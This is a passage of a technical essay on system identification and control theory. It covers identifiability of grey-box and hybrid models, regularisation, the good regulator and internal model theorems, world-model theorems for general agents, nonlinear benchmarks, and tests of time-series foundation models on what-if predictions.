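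A model with the right equations can predict well even when its constants are badly wrong. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* includes a test on a simulated racing car whose 16 constants were known. One method estimated the hidden states and the constants together by minimising a single error. Its constants were wrong by 68 per cent on average at the start and 69 per cent at the end. Two others first estimated the car's sideways speed, which no sensor measured, and then treated that estimate as a measurement, so errors in it distorted the constants. They started with constants within 5 per cent of the truth and finished 23 and 162 per cent wrong, although their mean squared one-step prediction errors on validation data were below 0.0001. The paper's own method, which re-estimates the states whenever it changes the constants, cut the average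 error in the constants from 68 to 7.5 per cent.

Among the rival methods, the one whose constants were 162 per cent wrong predicted the real racing car best. Nobody knows the real car's true constants, so the methods could be ranked on it only by how well they predicted.

### Precise but false constants

Wrong equations cause a different failure. Suppose a tap draws water from the tank at a constant rate of 0.2, and the engineer does not know about it. The true system is

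dh/dt = −√h − 0.2 + u

and the engineer fits dh/dt = −k√h + u to a record that stays near a level of 1. Holding that level takes an inflow of 1.2, so the fit gives k = 1.2 when the true value is 1. A hundred times as many readings would make the error bar ten times narrower, but it would still be centred on 1.2. The usual formulas for error bars assume that the equations are correct.

Fitting the model again under other conditions can reveal the mistake. Holding the water at a level of 4 takes an inflow of 2.2, which gives k = 1.1 instead of the earlier 1.2. Since k describes the hole, it should not depend on the depth of the water above it, so the engineer can infer from the change that the equation is missing something.

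Steady estimates are weaker evidence, because a record that stayed at a level of 1 would give a steady estimate of 1.2. In *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching*, Singh and colleagues report that their estimated constants typically varied by 5 per cent or less between stretches of a simulated trajectory. They also compared the constants with the true values on three systems. Their method forecast all three better than an older grey-box method did, but its constants were only about as accurate as the older method's.

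### When the network absorbs the physics

A hybrid model can account for the tap because its network can learn the missing −0.2. But as the earlier example with k = 0.5 showed, the network can also represent part of the outflow in place of the physical equation, without changing the predictions.

Takeishi and Kalousis (2023) prove in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models* that if a grey-box model's neural network is flexible enough to approximate any function, it can fit the training data about equally well whatever physical constants are chosen, because it only has to learn what those constants leave unexplained. Prediction error on those data therefore cannot be used to choose the constants. The proof does not cover models in which the network's output has to pass through the physical formula, because the network cannot bypass the formula.

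The common remedy is to penalise the size of the network's output, as Yuan Yin and colleagues did in 2021 in a method called APHYNITY. Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, explain why this works when the form of the physics is fixed. Let r be the part of the motion that the physical equation leaves unexplained and n the network's output. The computer minimises the average of

(r − n)² + λn²

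For any given r, the best network is n = r/(1 + λ), and substituting it gives λ/(1 + λ) times r². Because that factor is fixed, the best physical constants minimize the average of r², so they are the same ordinary least-squares values we would get without the network.

The penalty does produce a unique answer, but it attributes to the physical part of the model any effect that resembles it in the data. For the tank with the unknown tap, the answer is the same false 1.2 that the engineer got without a network, because near a level of 1 a slightly larger hole has the same effect as the tap. A record divided equally among levels of 1, 4 and 9 would give about 1.09.

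### The choice of penalty

Takeishi and Kalousis object that the penalty, or regulariser, then decides the value of the constants, and that modellers often have no good reason to prefer one penalty to another. They illustrate this with data from y = sin x + cos x plus a little noise. The "physical" part of the model is a sin(x + c), with a and c unknown, and a network supplies the rest. The model predicts about equally well for nearly all values of a and c. Without the noise, and over a full cycle, a little algebra gives the values that different penalties select:

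| Penalty favours | Selected constants | Left to the network |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest possible network output | a = √2, c = π/4 | Nothing |
| No correlation between physics and network | Any pair with a = sin c + cos c, or a = 0 | Depends on the pair |
| No correlation, and outputs of equal size | a = 1, with c = 0 or c = π/2 | cos x or sin x |

Someone who believes the physics should explain as much as possible will choose the first row. Someone who knows a separate mechanism contributes the cosine will want a = 1 and c = 0, but the third row still leaves two candidates. Takeishi and Kalousis note that a penalty on c² would single out c = 0, but that hardly anyone could justify this penalty without already knowing how the data were generated.

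One proposal is to postpone the choice of penalty until after training. The modeller trains the network with the physical constants as extra inputs, drawn at random from a plausible range, so that it learns to compensate for any values in that range. The modeller can then plot each candidate penalty against the constants without retraining. A sharp minimum means that the penalty selects a value for the constant, but where the curve is flat, the modeller should not interpret that constant.

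Takeishi and Kalousis tried this on a simulated pendulum with an unknown controller. The model predicted well at every value of the physical constant they tested, and two penalties were lowest at slightly different values. In a simulated chemical reaction with diffusion, the penalty on network size, which earlier studies had used, did not have its minimum at the true constants. The product of that penalty and the correlation penalty had several minima, one of them at the true values. They do not treat this as a reason to recommend the product, because a modeller with real data could not have known which minimum was right.

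For real records of algae and the tiny animals that eat them, the physical part was a standard predator–prey model with four constants. The penalty had some kind of minimum for three of them but barely changed with the fourth, the growth rate of the algae, so the researchers advise against interpreting that estimate yet. Plots of the penalty show how much of an estimate came from the penalty, but not which penalty is correct. They become hard to use beyond about 20 constants.

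### Recovering equations and missing parameters

The size penalty has a further weakness when the computer also selects the physical terms from a list, as in SINDy. A continuous selection penalty shrinks every coefficient a little, and the network then relearns part of the physics already on the list. Richter and Kilbertus give an example in which the true equation is the sum of two terms, both on the list. With a size penalty of 1 and a selection penalty of 0.2, the best fit gives each term a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 1, and the network adds another 0.1 of each.

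Their remedy, OrthoReg, penalises any correlation between the network's output and each term on the list. They tested it on a simulated pendulum with three forces that the list could not express, and scored the selected terms from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more true terms and fewer false ones. OrthoReg scored 0.93, against 0.61 for the size penalty and 0.43 with no network. But its error in simulating familiar conditions was about twelve times that of the size penalty. In one test under unfamiliar conditions, its error in the rates of change was several hundred times smaller than the size penalty's, and in another the two methods simulated about equally badly. On a second system they scored 0.63 and 0.59, a difference within the scatter between runs. Richter and Kilbertus also found that OrthoReg's advantage shrinks when the missing physics resembles terms on the list. The unknown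 tap is such a case, since a correlation penalty would also push k towards 1.2.

More varied data can help where a penalty cannot. In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026) use records from several systems that obey the same law with different parameter values. One example is a pendulum with friction and a periodic push. The physical part of the model describes only a free, frictionless pendulum, so the network has to represent the friction and the push. To interpret one record, the network receives a few others from the same pendulum, so that it can detect what they have in common.

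Their theorem gives a sufficient number of different parameter settings. For three missing parameters, each with a distribution described by two statistics, that number is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. In their experiment, the correlation between the network's internal variables and the true missing parameters passed 0.85 at seven settings and levelled off from eight. However, under the theorem each internal variable may be a mixture of the true parameters, so it need not correspond to friction or to the strength of the push alone. The estimated constant in the physical part also became more accurate, but it improved less.

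The same experiment suggests that engineers who do not know the true constants can test a model by keeping its estimated parameters and predicting the same system from a different starting position. Two older hybrid methods and the new one reproduced the records they were given about equally well, with mean squared errors between 0.03 and 0.05. When the pendulum started from a different position, the older methods' errors rose to 1.7 and 2.4, while the new method's error was 0.07. In the same kind of test on videos of a real double pendulum, the older methods' errors rose by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, and the new method's error stayed close to its original level. Failing such a test shows that the model has not captured what stays the same from one run to the next, but passing does not prove that a constant is right, because in the tank k = 0.5 with a compensating network would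 pass too.

Singh, Falkiewicz and Kalousis (2025), in *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics*, take the constants as given and test whether a model uses them properly. They had simulated runs with known constants and unlabelled observed runs, but no record of which simulated run corresponded to which observed run. A model can make the simulated runs closely resemble the observed ones as a group while still matching individual runs wrongly, for instance by turning a fast simulated pendulum into a slow observed one. To avoid this, their method favours the smallest change to each simulated run. On a pendulum with known answers, the relative error was about 1 per cent when the model included a physical equation and 9 per cent when it did not. On two other systems, a grey-box model trained without the smallest-change rule did about as well, so most of the benefit there seems to have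 come from the physics.

### Black-box models that agree on the data

Black-box models have a similar problem, although they have no physical constants to get wrong. Suppose two pumps feed a tank, the operators have always run both at the same voltage, and the inflow has always been twice that voltage. Three networks might have learned

inflow = 2u₁, inflow = u₁ + u₂, inflow = 2u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the two voltages. The networks agree on every reading, and also on any validation data that the operators collect in the usual way. If the first pump stops while the second runs at 1 volt, the networks predict inflows of 0, 1 and 2. The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Takeishi and Kalousis apply the term to the constants of grey-box models as well.

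A grey-box model of this tank would be no better at separating the pumps, but it would have a named constant for each. An engineer who noticed that the data determined only the sum of these constants could then measure one pump directly. A network with hundreds of weights has the same ambiguity, but none of its weights stands for a particular pump. Engineers can look for the ambiguity by training several networks from different random starts and comparing the changes in output they predict for a different input.

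If the networks disagree, at least some of them are wrong about the mechanism, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may only share an inductive bias. A penalty on squared coefficients is 4 for 2u₁, 4 for 2u₂ and 2 for u₁ + u₂, so every run would produce the equal split, even if one of the pumps had never worked. Briefly running the pumps at different voltages would show which model is right.

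## Whether successful control implies a model of the system

A very common kind of controller works well while containing almost no information about the system it runs. Successful control therefore doesn't imply a correct model of the system, even though a controller has to act on the system and not just predict it. Accurate prediction doesn't imply one either, since a network can predict a tank's level well while modelling the wrong pump as the one that fills it.

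Let a plant, as engineers call the system under control, obey

dy/dt = −y + bu + d

where y is the output, u is the input, b is the strength of the input's effect and d is a constant disturbance. To hold y at a target r, the engineer can use integral control, which changes the input at a rate proportional to the error:

du/dt = −k(y − r)

While y is below the target, u keeps rising, and it comes to rest only when y equals r. Neither b nor d appears in the rule. If e stands for the error y − r, differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

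d²e/dt² + de/dt + bke = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction, so the error decays to zero for any positive b and k, whatever the value of d. Integral control needs no calibration, and most industrial controllers rely on it, as Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) note in *Regulation without calibration*.

Suppose the target is 2. A plant with b = 1 and d = 0 needs a steady input of u = 2, and so does a plant with b = 2 and d = −2, because 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. Someone who examined the settled controller would find u = 2 in both cases and could not tell which plant it was controlling. Yet the plants would respond differently to other inputs. At u = 3, the first would settle at 3 and the second at 4.

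The approach to the target contains more information, because the error equation includes b. An engineer who knew k and recorded how the error decayed could estimate b. But that would be system identification by the engineer, not by the controller, which keeps no such record.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that anyone who wants good control has to make a model. They consider a system in some state, a regulator that acts, and an outcome that depends on both. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

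H = −(sum over outcomes of p log p)

where p is the probability of each outcome. H is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H as small as possible.

The main step of the proof shows that all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in a certain state it sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If A occurs 60 per cent of the time overall and B 40 per cent, H is 0.97 bits. If the regulator took the first action more often, so that the split became 70 to 30, H would fall to 0.88 bits, so the regulator could not have been optimal. Because the actions taken in a given state all lead to the same outcome, the regulator can use just one of them without changing H. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always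 takes the same action in a given state, which makes its action a function of the system's state.

In the theorem, "model" means only such a function. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, though they call those regulators unnecessarily complex. So they did not prove the "every" in their title.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. Under the theorem, a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system. Even a regulator that takes the same action in every state can qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's full state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Finally, the theorem judges regulation by the entropy of the outcome, which measures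 only how constant the outcome is, so a heater that held a room at exactly 50 degrees would get a perfect score even if that temperature was unwanted.

The integral controller passes this test too. Once it has settled, its output is u = (r − d)/b, which is a function of the plant. But many different plants give the same u, so u is not enough to identify the plant.

Conant and Ashby had a low opinion of controllers that act only after an error occurs. In their example, one centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air early enough for the body to prevent this cooling. The criticism applies to the integral controller while it approaches its target, but under a constant disturbance its error eventually settles to zero.

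According to Wentworth, a regulator does need a model if it must learn about the system before it receives its task, keep no more information than it needs in the meantime, and then act optimally. For example, an engineer might study a plant exactly and leave a note for a colleague, who will hear the target later and must set the right input at once. If the target is always 2, the note for either of the two plants above need only read "2". If the target might also be 3, the notes must differ, because that target requires an input of 3 for the first plant and 2.5 for the second.

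Two possible targets are enough to distinguish any two plants, because the required input (r − d)/b is a straight line when plotted against r, and two different lines cross at most once. The note must therefore determine both b and d, however it encodes them. If the engineer is unsure which plant it is and the set of tasks is rich enough, the note must determine the probability of each possible plant.

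This argument does not apply to the integral controller, because the controller keeps measuring. Given a target of 3, it would adjust the input in response to the error until the input settled at 3 on one plant and 2.5 on the other. Feedback can replace a model as long as the errors along the way do no harm.

### The internal model principle

Integral control does contain a model, but only of the source of the disturbance. In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved for linear systems that perfect and robust control requires such a model. Control is robust if the error still goes to zero after small changes in the plant. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) extends the argument to systems described only by sets and functions.

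A constant disturbance obeys dw/dt = 0. When the error is zero, the integral rule becomes du/dt = 0, which is the same equation. The equations match because a controller driven only by the error has no input once the error is zero. The disturbance continues, so the controller must keep producing the cancelling signal without input. Its equations must therefore be able to generate any signal that the disturbance's equations can.

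A controller without the right equations leaves an error. The earlier controller, which set the input to 100 times the gap, stopped at 99 per cent of its target because closing the gap would have reduced the input to zero. An engineer who knew that b = 1 and d = 0 could reach a target of 2 without feedback by fixing the input at 2, but if b drifted to 1.1, the output would settle at 2.2. The proof therefore has to require robustness to such changes.

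Integral control fails against a disturbance of another form. Let b = k = 1 and let the disturbance be sin t. The error equation becomes

d²e/dt² + de/dt + e = cos t

and the error settles into sin t, a swing of 1 in each direction. With the input held constant the swing would have been only 0.71, so in this case the controller makes matters worse. To remove the error, the engineer has to build in an oscillator with the frequency of the disturbance. The lecture notes *Output Regulation and Internal Model Principle* point out that the generator of such a wave fixes its frequency but not its amplitude or phase. Feedback can find those two, just as it finds the size of a constant disturbance. According to *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017), what has to be built in is the unstable part of the signal generator, so a disturbance that dies away by itself needs no copy.

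The copy has to be exact, which Sepulchre and colleagues regard as the main obstacle to applying the theory more widely. A constant signal has no frequency to match, but to make one pendulum follow another exactly, their controller needs the second pendulum's stiffness and damping. A controller can estimate such values as it runs, but in their judgement this adaptation has historically made controllers less robust. They suggest a weaker goal, such as matching only the moments when the pendulums pass through the vertical. No theory of this weaker kind of control exists yet.

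Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, adds that the classical principle is a result about linear systems and that nonlinear versions need further conditions. He proposes a looser definition, under which a controller contains a model of the world if knowing the controller shortens the shortest possible description of the world. He proves that when a controller makes the output much more compressible, the controller and the world are unlikely to share only a little information. However, this probability comes from a prior that favours short programs. An integral controller is a very short program, so it can share very little information with any plant, yet such controllers routinely steady complicated plants.

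In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define exactly the kind of model involved. One system models a second if every state of the second corresponds to a state of the first, and the correspondence still holds after both systems advance a step. For example, a 12-hour clock models a 24-hour clock. Three o'clock corresponds to 15:00, and an hour later four o'clock corresponds to 16:00. The 12-hour clock doesn't distinguish morning from afternoon, but the definition allows this. It also allows trivial models, such as a clock on a river bank, which models the combined system of clock and river even though nobody could learn anything about the river from it.

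### Beliefs in the eye of an observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. Under their definition, a regulator has a model if an outside observer can interpret its states as beliefs about its environment. As these beliefs change, they may rule out only what the sensor readings exclude, though they may also lose information over time.

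Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees by switching the heater on at 19, switching it off at 21, and leaving it unchanged at 20. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. If the thermostat starts in the correct state, the heater is on only at 19 or 20 degrees and off only at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. After a step of heating, a reasoner who started with the first belief would expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the reasoner would conclude that the room is at 21, while the thermostat switches to "off", which stands for "20 or 21". This is less precise than the reasoner's conclusion but consistent with it.

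The general proof works the same way. A regulator counts as successful if there is a set of pairs, each consisting of a regulator state and an environment state, in which every pair is acceptable and leads to another pair in the set. The belief assigned to a regulator state is the list of environment states paired with it. Because no step leads out of the set, the beliefs always update consistently.

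The theorem covers regulators with no model in any ordinary sense. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer can credit it with one permanent belief, that the door is somewhere acceptable. They call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes with every clue. Most regulators lie somewhere in between. Virgo and colleagues do not accept Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always start by building a model. They also stress that the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the regulator, since another observer could choose a different goal or set of pairs.

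The integral controller is one of the cases in between. If it runs in discrete steps, and b and d count as fixed parts of its environment, an observer can interpret a settled input of 2 as the belief that 2b + d = 2. This single equation has two unknowns, and both plants described earlier satisfy it.

### Agents with many goals

Pursuing a single fixed goal takes little knowledge of the environment, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that pursuing a wide enough range of goals takes much more. The paper defines an agent as a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It defines a world model as a table of approximate probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone with an accurate table could simulate the environment and plan for any goal.

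The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then bringing about a certain transition on the next step, as well as choices between such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the depth n. The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to that depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, one can then work out every probability P with

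error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 101 and at most 0.007 at a depth of 10,001.

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.3. The questioner sets the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: it pulls the lever 100 times and the gate opens at most r times, or it pulls the lever 100 times and the gate opens more than r times. The agent must commit to one alternative with its first action. For small r, a perfect agent bets on "more than r", and it switches to "at most r" when r reaches 30, the median number of openings. The questioner divides 30 by 100 and gets 0.3. The agent never has to pull the lever, because the questioner needs only its first action for each value of r. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, so the bound depends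 on δ.

Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for short-sighted agents. If an agent is perfect only at goals that concern the next state, its choices put no useful bound on any of the probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is best. It would choose a lever that works with probability 0.3 over one that works with probability 0.2, and would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1.

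Even a far-sighted agent may contain no information about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at a depth of 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. The agent could therefore treat the transition as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. In many machines, the transitions that matter most to safety are rare.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their trained agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error of the recovered table still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem implies for a better agent. So the method can work outside its assumptions, at least in a small environment.

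*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes two of the assumptions. This version covers agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The method needs this limit because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would contain no information.

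He also simplified the goals. Instead of counting openings, the questioner can ask the agent to choose between one opening and several failures in a row. For the lever above, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have a probability of 0.24, so a perfect agent will prefer three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. From those two answers, the questioner can tell that the probability of an opening is between 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that do not choose at random, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than before.

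Cifuentes qualifies his third extension, which covers agents that cannot see the full state. The questioner still states the goals in terms of the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. The goals also have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can succeed by moving at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes also suspects that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

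### Crude models and good controllers

Engineers often use a model to design a controller, even if the finished controller contains little of it. As an earlier example showed, a model that leaves out the term −y can simulate badly and still lead to a good controller. A model that simulates almost perfectly can also lead to a controller that fails.

Suppose the same system has a short delay, so that y changes at the rate −y(t) + u(t − 0.02). Model A includes the −y term but not the delay. After the input steps from 0 to 1, its output is never wrong by more than 0.02. Model B includes the delay but not the −y term, so its output keeps rising. After ten units of time it has reached 9.98, while the real output is almost exactly 1. Model A would do far better on any ordinary test of simulation.

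The engineer now wants a controller that sets the input to K times the gap between target and output. With model A, every positive K is stable and a larger K leaves a smaller error, so K = 100 looks excellent. On the real system with K = 100, each correction takes effect too late, and the output swings more and more widely. With model B, the loop becomes unstable once K passes about 79, so an engineer using it would stay well below that value. With K = 20, the real output settles at 95 per cent of the target.

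Feedback by itself corrects slow errors, such as the missing −y. But it cannot tolerate model errors at speeds where the loop would start to oscillate, because a late correction there pushes the output the wrong way. Engineers who identify models for control therefore try to make them accurate at those speeds and accept errors elsewhere. They often do this by collecting data while a controller is already running.

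### Models that a person can read

A controller's readability does not show how much of a model it contains. An integral controller is a single equation that anyone can read, but it holds almost no information about the plant. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem contain a great deal of information, but it is spread over their responses to a very large number of possible goals, so a person may be unable to read it. The theorem proves that the information is there, but not that the agent uses it to plan or stores it in a separate part. Those questions have to be tested by experiments on the insides of networks.

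Richens and colleagues hope that people will extract such models and use them to check an agent's plans, since the models become more accurate as the agents become more capable. The full table for their test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries, which a patient person could read. But a machine with 30 components, each either working or broken, has more than a billion states. The questioner also needs a list of the states beforehand to set the goals, so the method cannot supply a concept that the questioner lacks.

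If an agent acts consistently on a mistaken model of its environment, the same method recovers that model. Someone could use it to learn what the agent was relying on, but would need other evidence to find out whether the model was true.

An accurate table would answer many what-if questions, because it gives the likely result of each action, but it would be less help in explaining those results. Richens and colleagues point out that when two quantities change within the same step, the table generally does not determine which one influences the other. If a bearing's temperature and vibration always rose in the same step, someone with the whole table might still not know whether the heat caused the vibration or the vibration caused the heat.

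The integral controller leaves its operator with a similar problem. Suppose it is holding the first plant at 2 when the actuator wears and b falls from 1 to 0.5. The output dips and returns to 2, so an operator who watches only the output may notice nothing. The input rises from 2 to 4, but it would rise by the same amount if the actuator were sound and a new load changed d from 0 to −2. The operator can separate the two cases by raising the target slightly, to 2.1. The input then rises by 0.2 if the actuator is worn and by 0.1 if it is not.

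## Tests on systems whose true behaviour is known

In a simulation, a researcher can find out how a plant would have responded to a different input. The computer saves the plant's state, runs the plant forward with one input, then returns to the saved state and runs it forward with another. The difference between the two runs is the exact effect of changing the input, and the researcher can compare any model's prediction with it. This isn't possible on a real machine, because an operator who raises the target sees what follows but never finds out what the machine would have done at that moment if the target had stayed the same.

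Engineers can record the behaviour of a device whose workings they know and publish the data, so that everyone fits models to the same measurements. Three of these benchmark datasets appear repeatedly in studies of black-box and grey-box models.

The Silverbox is an electronic imitation of a weight on a stiffening spring. If x is the position of the weight and u is the force on it, then

m x″ + c x′ + kx + αx³ = u

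where αx³ is the stiffening. Engineers call this system a Duffing oscillator. The Wiener–Hammerstein benchmark is a circuit in which a diode limits the signal between two filters. The record covers only the two ends of the chain, so a model has to infer from outside what the diode does. Cascaded Tanks is the two-tank rig from Uppsala, with short records of 1,024 readings each for fitting and testing.

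### Rules for a fair comparison

*Wiener-Hammerstein Benchmark* (Schoukens, Suykens and Ljung, 2009) requires participants to fit their models to the first 100,000 readings and then simulate the other 88,000, which they may not use for tuning. The official data loader, *nonlinear_benchmarks*, now divides each record in the same way for every user. It also supplies a few measured outputs at the start of each test, 50 for the Silverbox and four for the tanks, for estimating the model's starting state. These outputs do not count towards the score.

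Even when data are shared, comparing a new network only with other networks is not enough. For this reason, Champneys, Beintema and colleagues ran ten standard methods on five benchmarks without tailoring them (*Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks*, 2024). On the Wiener–Hammerstein circuit, recurrent networks, which carry a state from step to step, had simulation errors of 4 to 7 millivolts, compared with 43 for linear models. But on a positioning machine with friction, the better linear model had an error of 5.5 millimetres, compared with 74 to 220 for the recurrent networks.

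The smallest error that Champneys and colleagues list for the tanks is 0.191 volts, from a grey-box model that combined the tank equations with a flexible statistical model. The best of their ten standard methods had an error of 0.396 volts. A black-box method described in *Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) has since simulated the tanks about as well as models with extra knowledge of the system, although it did worse than those models on the Silverbox.

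### Testing outside the training range

Suppose the force of a spring is x + x³ and an engineer has data up to x = 1. A network made of straight-line pieces could fit that range almost perfectly. Beyond the data, it continues in a straight line with a slope of about 4, so at x = 1.5 it predicts a force of 4.0, while the true force is 4.9. A cubic polynomial fitted to the same data would predict 4.9. Testing within the training range could not distinguish the two models. *Comparative Evaluation Of Nonlinear Identification Approaches* (2015) criticises the usual way of validating models for hiding how much the choice of basic shape affects predictions outside that range.

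One of the Silverbox tests does go outside the range of the training data. Floren and Swevers (2026) describe it in *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification*. The circuit receives random noise whose strength changes steadily, which gives the plotted record the shape of an arrowhead. The first 32,000 of the 40,475 readings stay within the training range, and the rest exceed it. Champneys and colleagues give the error for the first part and for the whole test, so one can calculate the error for the last part.

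| Model | Error within range (mV) | Error on whole test (mV) | Error beyond range, calculated (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear state-space | 6.58 | 14.4 | 29 |
| Neural NARX | 2.40 | 5.18 | 10 |
| Polynomial NARX | 0.57 | 2.25 | 4.8 |
| SUBNET | 0.32 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Errors grew by a factor of four to nine in the last part, where the input is about twice as strong. The stronger input alone might have doubled them, even if the models were equally good throughout. A polynomial state-space model, by contrast, had an error of only 0.26 millivolts on the whole test, so its error beyond the range was at most 0.57 millivolts. Its form happens to match the circuit, whose nonlinearity is a polynomial. The polynomial NARX model did worse, perhaps partly because it left out all products of different regressors.

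Schoukens and colleagues deliberately kept extrapolation out of the Wiener–Hammerstein benchmark. They argue that someone can always construct a system that behaves badly for one kind of model and suits another perfectly. That is a good reason not to rank methods in general by how they extrapolate. But an engineer has one particular machine, and the intended advantage of a grey-box model is that the engineer knows which form of model suits that machine.

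### What-if questions with exact answers

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many records of all kinds. It can forecast a new system from that system's recent record without further fitting. Some of these models also accept planned future inputs, so they might answer what-if questions about any plant without anyone identifying it first. Hong-In Won tested three of them in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (October 2026): Chronos-2 from Amazon, TimesFM-2.5 from Google, and TabPFN-TS, which uses a network from Prior Labs.

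In the main test, each model received 1,024 readings of a simulated plant's input and output and then forecast the next 128 outputs twice, once for each of two future inputs. The predicted effect is the difference between the two forecasts, and the true effect is the difference between the plant's two actual responses. The what-if error is

size of (predicted effect − true effect) / size of true effect

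where "size" is the square root of the sum of squares over the 128 steps. An error of 0 is perfect, and a model that ignores the input scores 1. Say that a new input would raise the output from 10 to 12 throughout, and the model forecasts 10.1 for the old input and 11.1 for the new one. The first forecast is only 1 per cent out, but the predicted effect is 1 instead of 2, so the what-if error is 0.5.

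Won asked six such questions about every plant: half the input, double the input, no input, an added step, a sine wave at the plant's resonance and a fresh random signal. The score for each type of plant is the median over 30 examples. For comparison, Won fitted six structure-free identifiers, which assume no particular physics, to the same readings. They ranged from ARX, a NARX model in which g is linear, to a small neural network. The table gives the score of whichever identifier did best on the test plants themselves, which slightly favours the classical methods.

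| Simulated plant | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | Best structure-free identifier | Grey-box with true equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response with a delay | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.00 | not run |
| Simple oscillator | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 | not run |
| Oscillator with two resonances | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.10 | not run |
| Duffing oscillator | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Wiener–Hammerstein | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
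| Friction | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Hysteresis | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 | not run |

The table omits TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS because their errors were all within 0.02 of 1. These errors came from how the models take in the input. TimesFM-2.5, for instance, relates each output only to the input at the same moment, so it cannot represent a push that moves the weight later. When Won also supplied 32 past values of the input, the model began to respond but was still far less accurate than the classical methods.

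Chronos-2 uses past inputs, and the effects it predicted had the right direction but only 0.33 to 0.80 of the right size. For the simple oscillator, even the best scaling would have reduced the error only to 0.56, because the shape of the response was also wrong. Chronos-2's error was still 0.57 with 8,192 readings, while ARX's was 0.02 with 256. ARX has an advantage here because a sampled linear oscillator obeys an ARX equation with four coefficients, so only those four have to be estimated.

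Chronos-2 made better forecasts when the recorded output was noisier, although noise normally makes identification harder. Adding random noise to the record and averaging four forecasts cut its error on the simple oscillator from 0.67 to 0.36. Won's experiments do not establish why the noise helped.

### Why the grey-box score is a bound

For the Duffing oscillator, Won gave the grey-box model the equations that had generated the data, so the computer had to find only the constants, the starting state and the scale of the output. Won therefore treats the model's error of 0.00 as a bound, not as a score to compare with the other methods' 0.14 and 0.79. The result shows that 1,024 slightly noisy readings contain enough information to answer the questions almost exactly, so the other methods' errors are not due to poor data.

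In a fair contest, the engineer would have to choose the equations without seeing the simulator's code. An engineer who left out the cubic term would have fitted a linear oscillator, and one who missed a disturbance could have got precise but false constants, as with the tank and the unknown tap. Won did not test grey-box models with partly wrong physics, so the study doesn't show how quickly their advantage disappears as the equations get worse.

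### Why ordinary tests missed the weak response

Won also tried Chronos-2 on the real Wiener–Hammerstein circuit, where only ordinary forecasts can be scored. Its error was 0.556, on a scale where 1 is the error from always predicting the average output. The error rose by 0.68 when Won replaced the future input with one from another part of the record, so the model was using the input. Neither number shows that its response to the input was too weak, because a poor estimate of the starting state or a constant offset can also cause error. In a paired test, both forecasts start from the same record, so subtracting one from the other cancels any error they share and leaves only the response to the change in input.

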